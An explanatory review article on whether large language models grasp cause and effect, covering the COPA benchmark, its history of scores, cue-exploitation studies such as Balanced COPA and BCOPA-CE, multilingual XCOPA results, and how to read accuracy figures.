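# Whether large language models understand cause and effect: the evidence from COPA, e-CARE and HeadlineCause

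## What it means to test a model's grasp of cause and effect

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. It can answer questions, translate and write. Researchers disagree about whether such models understand cause and effect or only reproduce the way people write about it. Much of the debate draws on three collections of short questions called COPA, e-CARE and HeadlineCause. In COPA, the task is to pick the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event. e-CARE adds written explanations to similar questions. The questions in HeadlineCause are about whether one news event led to another.

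A typical COPA question, given by Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, asks whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant struck him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet. The event the question starts from, here the man's collapse, is the *premise*, and the two candidate answers are the *alternatives*. Both alternatives are conceivable, and neither follows logically from the premise, but people easily choose the blow to the head. The same correct answer from a model is harder to interpret, because at least four different things could have produced it: a surface cue, a remembered fact, a sense of which events usually go together, or a judgement that the man would not have collapsed without the blow.

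### Four routes to a right answer

A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording that predicts the right answer without any causal knowledge. For example, if question writers unknowingly tended to make the true causes longer than the false ones, a model could score well by picking the longer sentence. Researchers look for such cues with an *alternatives-only test*, which shows the model the two alternatives without the premise. If the alternatives are that an assailant struck a man and that an assailant took his wallet, there is no proper basis for choosing between them without the premise. If a model still does better than chance over many such questions, the alternatives contain surface cues. The test misses cues that depend on the match between premise and alternative, such as a shared word.

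A model could also answer a causal question correctly by recalling a fact. *Causal Parrots* (2023) gives the example of a model that correctly states that altitude affects temperature because an encyclopedia article says so, without working it out from measurements. A model that learns this way also absorbs false statements, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The extreme case is *contamination*, when a model's training data includes the test questions or very similar text. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, concede that COPA's test questions are available online and that models may have been trained on them. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, think the problem is general, and that a model can probably solve many causal tests by retrieving what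 it knows about the subject.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, propose separating memory from reasoning by replacing meaningful words with placeholders, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, and checking whether the model's answers change. This method is fair when the question states every causal link and probability needed to answer it, but less fair for everyday questions. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the official COPA page, gives the example of deciding whether a man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot or because he got a hole in his sock. If X5 replaces "hammer", nobody can tell that the object was heavy. A person would probably do worse too, and knowing that hammers are heavy is surely part of understanding that dropping one can break a toe.

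A model might also choose an answer based on which events usually occur together. Collapses and blows to the head appear in the same stories, but so do assailants and stolen wallets. Roemmele and Gordon explain that the wrong alternative in a COPA question is deliberately connected to the premise in meaning or time, but has no obvious causal link to it. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts*, by Luo, Sha and colleagues, shows how word counts can mislead here. In one example, someone knocks on a neighbour's door, and the neighbour either invites the visitor in or leaves the house. "Knock" and "invite" often appear near each other in stories, but so do "door" and "house", so a program that counts such pairs may choose the wrong ending.

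To most people, grasping a cause also means seeing that one event would not have happened without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds this idea in David Hume and its best-known modern version in David Lewis's 1973 work. On Lewis's account, where two separate events both occurred, the second causally depends on the first if it would not have occurred without the first. For example, if a man who was hit and robbed would still have fallen without the theft but not without the blow, his fall depends on the blow, not the theft.

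In making this comparison, Lewis holds the past fixed up to about the moment of the change, so if the assailant had not taken the wallet, he would still have hit the victim. This rule excludes "backtracking", such as reasoning that without the theft he would not have been a robber, and so would not have hit anyone. If backtracking were allowed, two effects of a common cause would count as causes of each other.

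The rule that an effect would not have happened without its cause has some awkward cases. In one, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds back only because the first has fired. The shot caused the death, although the dictator would have died without it. Lewis's answer was to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependent steps links them, here from the aim to the bullet in flight and from the bullet to the death. Everyday questions seldom involve a backup cause of this kind, so asking whether the effect would have happened otherwise is a workable standard for them.

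Researchers disagree about how well models grasp cause and effect. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes causal relations in a model as linguistic associations, often good enough to mimic human causal reasoning. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues instead that models infer causal structure from text, and that this structure matches the world if the training text is well chosen. A single right answer about the man and his wallet is consistent with both accounts. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the question without changing the causal relation, or change the relation while keeping most of the wording.

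### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and direction

Suppose burning toast sets off a kitchen smoke alarm. The alarm's working battery is a *necessary* cause of the noise, because the alarm would be silent without it, but it is not *sufficient*, because the alarm has a battery all year and is mostly quiet. Burning toast is more or less sufficient on an ordinary evening, but it is not necessary, because burning oil would also have set off the alarm.

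Toast is not necessary for alarms in general, but it was necessary on this one evening, because nothing else was burning and the alarm would not have sounded without it. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses this single-occasion sense and defines a necessary cause as a "but-for" cause, one without which the effect would not have happened. Its definition of a sufficient cause is stricter than the everyday one. The cause must bring about the effect in every setting that the causal model allows, and must contain nothing superfluous. Toast alone is not sufficient because the battery might be flat, so the cause must also include a charged battery.

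Luo and colleagues try to estimate necessity and sufficiency from text. Roughly, a cause counts as more necessary the more often it appears when writers mention the effect, P(cause | effect), and as more sufficient the more often the effect appears when writers mention the cause, P(effect | cause), with a correction for very common words. Rainfall scores as a necessary cause of flooding, and a typhoon as a sufficient cause of damage. But these scores depend on what people mention. Hardly anyone who describes a smoke alarm going off mentions the battery, so the battery would score close to zero for necessity even though it is plainly necessary.

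Someone can also know that two events are linked without knowing which caused the other. Rain makes mud more likely, and mud is evidence of recent rain, so the statistical link runs both ways even though the causation runs only from rain to mud. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) remarks in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the fact that mud does not cause rain.

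Some COPA questions can be answered without distinguishing cause from effect. A model that ignored the distinction could still answer the question about the broken toe correctly, because the hole in the sock is a poor answer either way. But if the question about the unconscious man had been about the effect instead of the cause, the stolen wallet would have been the better answer, because a thief could easily rob an unconscious man.

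Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns what observing one thing tells us about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. *Intervention* concerns what happens if somebody acts, for instance if a shop doubles a price. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets x instead of just observing it. Old sales figures cannot answer such a question, because customers may have reacted differently when the price rose in other circumstances. *Counterfactual* questions concern past events, such as whether aspirin stopped my headache. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Knowledge at a higher level answers questions at the levels below it, and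 Pearl argues that the reverse does not hold, however much data one collects. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the idea of an intervention already involves counterfactual thinking, which blurs the line between the upper two levels. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts this dispute and Pearl's reply that the two levels differ strongly in a technical sense.

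The wording of a question about why a man collapsed places it at the counterfactual level, but a model may be able to answer it from associations. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) accordingly separates choosing a plausible cause, which concerns causal relations that a text states or implies, from answering "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?" Success at choosing a plausible cause is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer the other two kinds of question.

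### Training, fine-tuning and prompts

Developers train most large language models by having them predict the next word of a text, billions of times. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right words a little more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. No step in this training marks one event as the cause of another, so any causal knowledge the model acquires is a by-product of predicting text in which people explain things. The makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT then tune the model further on people's judgements of its replies. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this particularly improves its handling of instructions that come without examples.

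*Fine-tuning* is further training on labelled examples of the task on which researchers will test the model. Brown and colleagues put the usual number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands. Some models need fine-tuning, including RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a text-reading model that learns by filling gaps. Its training procedure selects 15% of the words or word-pieces in a passage, blanks out most of them, and has the model restore the originals from the context on both sides. The training text came to over 160 gigabytes and included 63 million news articles. RoBERTa comes in a base size and a larger one, and neither follows instructions. To use it on COPA, researchers typically add a small output layer that scores each alternative together with the premise, then fine-tune the whole model on solved questions until the right alternative tends to get the higher score.

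A fine-tuned model has an advantage because it learns where the test's makers drew the line between a cause and a mere connection, and it can also learn their habits of wording. Brown and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models may exploit such spurious features, and that their scores may then overstate their ability at the underlying task.

Researchers can give chatbots the same tests without fine-tuning, using only a *prompt*, the text a user types in. A *zero-shot prompt* contains plain instructions and the question, with no solved examples. An *engineered prompt* is a zero-shot prompt reworded by hand to explain the task better, perhaps by adding that a cause must be more than an earlier event. *In-context learning* means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Roemmele and Gordon use four COPA questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Their prompt ends mid-sentence,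 just before the number of the right alternative, which the model has to supply.

"Learning" is a slightly odd word for this, because the model's parameters don't change. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to activate knowledge from the original training, while Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns the task on the spot or recognises one it has seen before.

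A model may score badly because the prompt was bad. Brown and colleagues note that a zero-shot prompt can be "unfairly hard", because even a person may not see what format or standard the questioner has in mind. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) add in *CausalEval* that changes in wording can make a model's answers inconsistent. A good score after much rewording may partly reflect the prompt writer's work, especially if they tried out different versions on the actual test questions.

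### Reading a score

COPA uses a forced-choice format, in which the model must pick one of the alternatives. In a yes-or-no format, the model is given a single pair of events and must decide whether one caused the other. Because a forced choice always includes an acceptable answer, a model that labels every pair of events as causal can still do well by ranking the better alternative first. On yes-or-no questions, the same model is wrong every time the events have no causal connection.

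*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right, and the *chance level* is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With two alternatives in random order, the chance level is 50%. A coin toss also gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, but always giving the same answer may score much higher. If the correct answer is "no" for 78 of 100 pairs of events and "yes" for the other 22, a model that always answers "no" scores 78%. This is the *constant-answer score*, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. The table compares it with the scores of a coin toss and an invented model that checks each pair for a causal link but reports too many.

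| Way of answering | Right on the 22 "yes" pairs | Right on the 78 "no" pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coin toss (on average) | 11 | 39 | 50% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 78 | 78% |
| Finds most causes, with many false alarms | 18 | 53 | 71% |

The invented model is less accurate than constant "no", although it is the only one of the two that can tell the pairs apart. Averaging the success rates on the two kinds of pair shows this difference. The model gets 82% of the "yes" pairs and 68% of the "no" pairs right, an average of 75%, while constant "no" gets 0% and 100%, an average of 50%. An accuracy of 75% on this test would be well above chance but still lower than that of always answering "no". An accuracy of 81% would not settle much either, because with only 100 questions, the luck of which pairs ended up in the test has a standard error of about four percentage points.

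## COPA: choosing the more plausible cause or effect

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is the oldest of the three tests. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published it in 2011. Until shortly before then, researchers who wanted to give computers common sense had mostly written rules in formal logic and tried them on a few problems. Gordon and colleagues write that progress was slow partly because laboratories had no common way to compare their systems. COPA gave them a shared test that a computer could score.

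### Writing and checking the questions

Half of COPA's 1,000 questions ask for a cause and half for an effect. *UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012) reports that the topics were picked at random from personal stories on blogs and from a Library of Congress list of subject terms for cataloguing pictures.

For each question, the author wrote two events with a clear causal link, using one as the premise and the other as the right answer. The author then added a wrong alternative that was related but not causal, which Roemmele and Gordon describe as particularly hard to write. In one question, the narrator pours water on a sleeping friend, who then either wakes up or snores. Snoring goes with sleep at least as naturally as waking does, so a program that relied only on which words appear together could easily choose the wrong answer.

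Two people then answered the 1,000 questions. They disagreed on 26, which Gordon and colleagues replaced with new questions on which the raters agreed. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, which measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If each rater chose the first alternative half the time, 26 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.95, slightly lower than the reported figure, but either value means that people hardly ever differ.

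Gordon and colleagues put human accuracy at 99%, and Roemmele and Gordon now treat it as 100%. These figures are so high partly because disputed questions were replaced. Replacing them makes sense for a test that needs an answer key, but it also means COPA contains only causal judgements that people find easy.

COPA has a development set of 500 questions, for building and tuning systems, and a test set of 500. The questions were shuffled before they were split, and the position of the right answer was randomised.

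### The better of two answers

In an example question from Gordon and colleagues, a man loses his balance on a ladder, and the reader must say whether he fell off or climbed up as a result. Neither is certain. He might grab a rung, steady himself and carry on up. Gordon and colleagues call the inference *defeasible*, meaning that further information could overturn it. Knowing which words go with "ladder" doesn't help much, because people both climb ladders and fall off them. Judged by what would have happened if the man had kept his balance, the fall is the effect, because he would not have fallen but might well have climbed up anyway.

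COPA does not impose that standard. Its questions ask "What was the cause of this?" or "What happened as a result?", and people use those words loosely. In one question, a girl gets her ears pierced because she wants to wear earrings, so a wish counts as the cause of an action. In another, a man removes his coat, and the possible results are that he enters the house or that he loosens his tie. The intended answer is presumably the tie, because people usually go indoors before they take their coats off. But removing a coat hardly makes a man loosen his tie; he does both when he gets home. Goodwin and colleagues use this question to show that COPA requires a sense of time, and a model could answer it correctly by knowing only the usual order of events.

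The right answer to a COPA question is only the more plausible of two alternatives, so the answer key doesn't show whether either is a likely effect on its own. If "He baked a cake" replaced "He fell off the ladder", then "He climbed up the ladder" would become the right answer, even though the premise was the same.

Some later descriptions lose this distinction. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) calls the right alternative the "true choice". In its example, bananas ripen, and the alternatives are that "we" squeeze them or eat them. Eating them is the better answer, but people do squeeze fruit to see whether it is ripe. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), which introduced an altered version called Balanced COPA, describes the wrong alternative as having no causal relation to the premise. Roemmele and Gordon require only that it have no *salient*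 causal relation to the premise.

COPA asks which of two alternatives is more plausible, so it doesn't test whether a model can judge how likely each one is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) split COPA's effect questions into single pairs of events and treated the plausibility of each pair as a matter of degree. It left out the cause questions because earlier studies had found that people's estimates of how likely a cause is are complicated. The models' judgements differed from people's. A model can thus rank two alternatives correctly and still misjudge how likely each one is. COPA's relative wording also makes it difficult to convert to a yes-or-no format, because the wrong alternative may still be plausible.

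### What word association could do

The first programs to beat chance on COPA made no attempt to represent events. They used *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by coincidence:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each word, and P(x, y) is the probability of finding both close together. If the words are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0.

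Suppose that in a collection of a million passages, "knock" appears in 1,000 and "invite" in 2,000. By chance alone, about two passages would contain both words. If 16 do, the fraction is 16/2 = 8 and the PMI, with logarithms to base 2, is 3. Suppose also that "house" appears in 20,000 passages, 40 of which contain "knock". That is more than the 16 shared with "invite", but chance would account for 20 of them, so the PMI is only 1. Dividing by the expected number keeps common words from scoring high just because they are common.

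The program calculates the PMI of each word in the premise with each word in an alternative, combines the results, and chooses the alternative with the higher score. Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon (2011) did this with the English books in Project Gutenberg, an online library, counting words as close if they were within five words of each other. The method scored 58.8% on the test set. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae used weblog stories instead in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (2011), and found that PMI was the best of the methods they tried. It scored 65.2% with nearly one million stories and a window of 25 words. With more than ten million stories, it scored 65.4%, which is one more correct answer.

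PMI works to some extent because causes and effects tend to appear together in writing. People also usually tell stories in order, as Luo and colleagues point out, so a version of PMI that accounts for word order can treat the earlier event as the more likely cause. Gordon and colleagues attribute the whole gain from the stories to their similarity to COPA's questions. That similarity is unsurprising, since many of the questions' topics came from weblogs. COPA's wrong alternatives were written to obstruct this kind of method, and a score of 65% suggests that they mostly did.

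More elaborate counting did not help much. When COPA became a shared task at SemEval-2012, a competition for language-processing systems, only Goodwin and colleagues submitted results. Their simpler system applied PMI to pairs of words in 8.4 million documents, mostly news. For the earrings question, the best pair of words from "wear earrings" and "pierced ears" scored −10.9, against −12.8 for the best pair with "tattoo", so the system correctly chose the piercing. It answered 61.8% of the test set correctly. A fuller system also used the order of events, phrases such as "brought on", and whether words were positive or negative. It answered 63.4% correctly, a gain of eight questions that was not statistically significant.

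Gordon and colleagues correctly concluded that counting nearby words was not enough. They also doubted that large collections of text could readily supply what the questions required, and suggested that programs might need to imagine the situation and reason about what could follow. Later models trained on text have nevertheless scored far above 65%, but it is still unclear whether they imagine situations or have learned much finer associations.

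### From 65% to nearly perfect

Luo and colleagues raised the score to 70.2% in 2016 by counting only words linked by causal expressions. They searched about 1.6 billion web pages for 53 such expressions, including "because" and "leads to", and recorded which words appeared on the cause side and which on the effect side. This produced over 62 million different cause–effect pairs. Their program could therefore distinguish rain causing wetness from wetness causing rain, which a plain count of neighbouring words cannot do.

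The next large gain came from neural networks first trained on unlabelled text. *Commonsense reasoning using path analysis on semantic networks* (Mtarji, 2019) reports 71.2% for a refinement of the word-pair method that handled multi-word expressions, and 78.6% for a fine-tuned transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. COPA joined SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in 2019. Roemmele and Gordon report that the best system at that time reached almost 85%. By 2023, researchers were comparing ChatGPT's score with that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

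Roemmele and Gordon tested eleven openly available models in 2024, using four solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Scores ranged from 53.2% for BLOOM-7B, barely above chance, to 97.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Size only partly explained the differences. BLOOM-176B, the largest model, scored 57.6%, while Microsoft's Phi-2, the smallest, scored 90.2% after training on text chosen or generated to resemble textbooks.

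| Reported | Method | Accuracy on COPA's English test questions |
|---|---|---:|
| 2011 | Word association in books | 58.8% |
| 2011 | Word association in ten million stories | 65.4% |
| 2012 | Best SemEval entry | 63.4% |
| 2016 | Word pairs linked by causal expressions | 70.2% |
| 2019 | Best system when COPA joined SuperGLUE | almost 85% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B, four solved examples | 97.6% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, solved examples | 96.0% |

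The 2025 figure comes from *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) and is for a model with only about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B. COPA scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, probably because developers would learn very little from another near-perfect result.

By 2024, COPA no longer separated the strongest models from one another, though it still separated weak models from good ones. With 500 questions, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/500), which is about two percentage points at 65% accuracy and one point at 95%. The two Llama models differ by 1.6 points, or eight questions (12 errors against 20), and they were also given different prompts.

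Comparing two systems question by question can be more sensitive. Gordon distributes a program with COPA that repeatedly swaps two systems' answers at random and checks how often a gap at least as large as the real one appears. If the smaller Llama model missed the same 12 questions as the larger one and eight more, random swaps would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If the two models missed entirely different questions, the figure would be about 20%. The overall scores don't show which questions each model missed.

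Because the test questions are online, models may have been trained on them, which makes the highest scores harder to interpret. On his COPA page, Gordon warns researchers that "unethical research practices can ruin your career, so obey the rules." This may deter them from tuning a system on the test questions, but it doesn't keep the questions out of training data collected automatically from the web. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a different worry, that the texts COPA drew on date mainly from August and September 2008 and may be in the models' training data. This seems less serious, because COPA's authors took topics from those texts but wrote the questions themselves.

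Roemmele and Gordon prompted the same eleven models to write about 1,000 new COPA questions each. None reproduced an original question other than those shown in the prompt. This is weak, indirect evidence against memorisation, because a model could recognise an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

The models then answered the questions they had written. Llama 2 70B chose the alternative it had written as the correct one 85.8% of the time, and BLOOM-7B only 51.2%. The models ranked in much the same order as on the original test, which would be surprising if the original scores came from memory alone. But Llama 2 70B's lower score on its own questions doesn't show how much memory had helped it on the original test, because many of the new questions were bad. Human raters accepted only 46% of the Llama 2 70B questions they checked. In one rejected question, from a smaller Llama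 model, people open an envelope and find either $1,000 or nothing, and neither is clearly the better answer.

### The same questions in other languages

XCOPA translates COPA into eleven languages, including some with little text available for training, such as Quechua and Haitian Creole. Translation changes the wording of a question but not the causal relation, since dropping a hammer on a toe has the same effect whatever language it is described in.

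Scores vary widely by language. *Blessing of Multilinguality* reports that Llama 3.1 8B gets 96.0% in English and 90.0% in Chinese, but 51.6% in Swahili, 27.6% in Quechua and 25.0% in Haitian Creole. Guessing would give about 50%, so it cannot explain the last two scores. Most likely, the model often gave no usable answer. Results for another model in the same study support this. Its Haitian Creole score rose from 16.0% to 51.0% when the irrelevant sentences added to its prompt were in several languages instead of English. Those sentences could hardly have taught it anything about causes, and the higher score is still only chance level.

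*SoT* (2025) reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a plain prompt, it scored 10.6% in Chinese, but a prompt that led it through the problem in structured steps raised this to 76.8%. With the structured prompt, it still scored between 50% and 52% in Estonian, Haitian Creole, Quechua, Swahili and Tamil.

These results are weak evidence about causal understanding, because a person who understands the causal relations in the questions but cannot read Quechua would also score 50% by guessing. The results do show that a model's ability to answer in English does not automatically carry over to another language, and that a low score may reflect poor reading or a badly formatted answer.

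Translated COPA questions also keep the original's assumptions about everyday life. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for 20 languages of Indonesia, instead uses COPA-style questions that depend on local culture. Only a handful of models scored reasonably well, and performance fell when the questions were in local languages. Some of the difficulty is that a model must know local customs to tell which event is likely to lead to another.

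## Whether models answer COPA from cues in the wording

A fine-tuned model sees 500 solved COPA questions before it takes the test, so it could learn how the right answers tend to be worded. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Pride Kavumba, Naoya Inoue and colleagues checked whether RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, an earlier model of similar size and design, had done this. The title refers to a horse that appeared to solve simple problems but was reacting to its handler's unintentional signals.

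### Words that point to the answer

The researchers first trained RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premises. It chose the right alternative 59.6% of the time, averaged over three training runs. A model that guessed would rarely score above 55% on 500 questions, so the alternatives alone must contain some cues to the right answer.

To find out what, the researchers counted words. They looked for questions in which a word appears in one alternative but not the other, because only there can the word help anyone choose. If there are m such questions out of n, and the word is in the right alternative in r of them, then:

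coverage = m / n

productivity = r / m

The word "a" appears in only one of the two alternatives in 106 of the 500 training questions, a coverage of 21.2%. That alternative is the right one in 61 of the 106, a productivity of 57.5%. A word that gives no information about the answer has a productivity of about 50%. "Was" is a stronger cue, with a productivity of 61.8%, but its coverage is only 11.0%. "The" has a productivity of 38.8%, so it tends to mark the wrong alternative, which is just as useful to a model.

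No single word helps much. Someone who always chose the alternative containing "a", and guessed at random when both or neither contained it, would score 0.212 × 57.5% + 0.788 × 50%, or 51.6%. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's 59.6% to imbalances like these, but the model must have combined many of them or used something else. Perhaps the right alternatives more often describe ordinary events. The researchers tried choosing by how common the words are in general English, but this scored only 53.5%, which they report as not significantly better than chance.

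### Easy and hard questions

The researchers then used the alternatives-only model to divide the test set into 190 *easy* questions, which the model got right in all three runs, and 310 *hard* ones, which it got wrong at least once. The division is rough. Some easy questions contain no cue, and the model got them right by chance. Some hard questions contain a cue that points to the wrong answer, so relying on cues should lower a model's score on the hard questions as well as raise it on the easy ones.

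With normal training, which included the premises, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones. The best earlier system, a word-pair method with no training on COPA's answers, had scored 75.3% and 69.0%. Most of BERT's improvement was therefore on questions a model could answer without reading the premise. RoBERTa scored 91.6% on the easy questions and 85.3% on the hard ones.

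### Mirrored questions

To test the models without these cues, the researchers created Balanced COPA. Five fluent English speakers wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training questions, so that the wrong alternative became the right one.

In one original question, a woman hums to herself, and the possible causes are "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous." The mirrored question keeps both alternatives, but now the woman trembles, so the better answer is that she was nervous. The word "a" is in the right alternative for the first question and the wrong one for the second, so its productivity over the pair is 50%. The same is true of "in", "good", "mood" and "nervous", and of every other word that separates two alternatives in the balanced set. A model given only the alternatives would get each pair twice with opposite answers, so it could not learn from the wording which alternative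 is right.

The mirrored questions are slightly harder for people. On samples of 100, the majority answer of three crowdworkers was right for 97% of the balanced questions and 100% of the original ones, and the workers agreed less often on the balanced questions. In one original question, the narrator receives a package and becomes curious about it. In the mirrored version, the narrator receives "someone's package" and takes it to the post office, and a hasty reader could easily miss the changed word.

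Only the training questions have mirror images. The researchers still tested the models on the original 500 test questions, with these results:

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-large | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-large | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT-large | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
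| RoBERTa-large | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With all 1,000 balanced questions, the gap between scores on easy and hard questions disappeared for both models. BERT's overall score fell by only two points, so it could do the task about as well without the cues. By contrast, other researchers had found that BERT's score on a different test, about the reasoning behind arguments, fell to chance once they neutralised the cues.

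### Whether RoBERTa used the cues

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues conclude that BERT exploited the cues and that RoBERTa apparently did not. On the hard questions, RoBERTa was far ahead of earlier systems, while BERT was only 2.9 points ahead of them. RoBERTa's overall score also rose after balanced training. The researchers also measured how strongly each model's output responded to small changes in its internal representation of a word. After balanced training, BERT responded less to several strong cues, including "went" and "down", while RoBERTa showed no clear pattern.

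But a model can be good at a task and still use cues when they are available. RoBERTa scored 6.3 points higher on the easy questions, a statistically significant difference, and the researchers concede at one point that this suggests some reliance on cues.

The easy questions might be easier for reasons other than cues. The word-pair method also did 6.3 points better on them, and it could not have learned COPA's cues because it never trained on COPA's answers. But if that were the whole explanation, RoBERTa should have kept its advantage on the easy questions after balanced training. When it trained on 500 balanced questions instead of 500 original ones, its accuracy on the hard questions hardly changed (85.3% and 85.4%), while its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 91.6% to 87.4%. This drop would be expected if RoBERTa had been using cues to answer some of the easy questions. However, the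 balanced questions are also less varied, because each pair of alternatives appears twice, and scores varied by one to three points between runs. The results therefore suggest but don't prove that RoBERTa made some use of cues, which differs from the study's main conclusion.

The cues added little to either model's score. If RoBERTa had done no better on the easy questions than on the hard ones, it would have answered 12 fewer of the 500 questions correctly, scoring 85.3% instead of 87.7%. BERT would have answered 23 fewer correctly. *CausalBERT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2021) also compared the two kinds of training and found even less effect. RoBERTa-large scored 90.3% when trained on the original questions and 90.2% when trained on the balanced ones, and BERT-large improved from 77.8% to 80.0%.

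Cues in the alternatives therefore explain only a small part of COPA scores. The later papers, e-CARE and HeadlineCause, check for such cues in their own ways.

### Scrambled alternatives

Mirroring does not remove cues that depend on the match between premise and alternative. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, looked for these cues by scrambling the words of each alternative. In a question about why a host cancelled a party, the correct answer, that she was certain she had the flu, became "She had was she the certain flu." RoBERTa still averaged 78% accuracy on the scrambled questions.

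The researchers conclude that 78% of COPA's questions contain cues of this kind. This doesn't follow, because a model that could solve 56% of the scrambled questions and guessed the rest would also score 78%. Scrambling also probably leaves more than surface cues. A person told that a man broke his toe would still choose "foot hammer his a on dropped he" as the cause, because they know hammers are heavy.

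They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on between 8 and 100 solved questions, written as sentences with a blank to fill. With 8 questions, it scored 83.0% on the test questions that most of the earlier models had solved in scrambled form, and 55.7% on the others. With 100, it scored 87.9% and 54.2%. The overall averages imply that the two lower scores come from only about 90 questions. RoBERTa had failed most of the time on the scrambled versions of those questions, so they probably include many that it finds difficult, whatever the reason.

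The same models made little use of cues in the alternatives alone. With 8 training questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the easy questions and 77.4% on the hard ones. With 100 training questions, the gap grew from 1.7 points to 4.6. A model apparently needs a fair number of solved examples to learn the cues in COPA's wording.

### Setting a cause against an effect

The scrambling result raises the possibility that models choose whichever alternative is more closely related to the premise, regardless of which event caused which. In *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, Han and Wang (2021) found that a program that measured only similarity of meaning scored 66.8% on COPA, close to the 69.5% they got from a fine-tuned BERT.

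They then added a third alternative to each test question. In one version this was a random sentence from elsewhere in the test, and in the other it was a copy of the premise. The copy is always wrong, because an event cannot cause itself, but it is as similar to the premise as a sentence can be. RoBERTa-large scored 83.3% with the random sentence and 66.7% with the copy. BERT fell from 59.3% to 11.6%, so it must usually have chosen the copy. A program that used counts of causal word pairs scored about 70% in both versions. This is some evidence that the neural models favour sentences similar to the premise. But the fine-tuning data contained no repeated sentences, so the models had no chance to learn that a copy is always wrong.

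Another experiment hid whether each question asked for a cause or an effect. Models such as RoBERTa get this information from the order of the sentences, because researchers put the supposed cause first and the supposed effect second. Han and Wang randomized the order, which reversed about half of the questions. They reasoned that a model that used the direction should get its usual score on the unchanged half and 50% on the reversed half. For RoBERTa, which normally scored 86.3%, that would be an average of about 68%. It scored 82.8%, which implies about 79% on the reversed questions.

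RoBERTa clearly made little use of the order. But 68% is a harsh standard, because people would not choose at random on the reversed questions either. Many would choose the hammer in both versions of the broken toe question, for example. The result reflects at least as much on COPA, since a model can score over 80% while making almost no use of whether the question is about a cause or an effect.

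Han and Wang therefore built BCOPA-CE, a test on which this is impossible. For each of COPA's 500 test premises, they kept the right answer and had writers replace the wrong one with a plausible answer to the opposite question. For example, COPA gives the premise "The accident was my fault" and asks for its effect. The right answer is "I felt guilty", and the wrong one is "I pressed charges." BCOPA-CE replaces the wrong one with "I was absent-minded", a plausible cause of the accident. The test asks about each premise twice, once for the cause and once for the effect, with the same two alternatives, for a total of 1,000 questions.

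Relatedness to the premise doesn't identify the right answer here, because both alternatives are related to it. Suppose a model associates accidents more strongly with guilt than with absent-mindedness, and ignores whether the question is about a cause or an effect. It will choose guilt for both questions and get one right. Over the whole test, such a model scores exactly 50%, as does one that relies only on the wording of the alternatives. To score higher, a model has to change its answer when the question changes from cause to effect.

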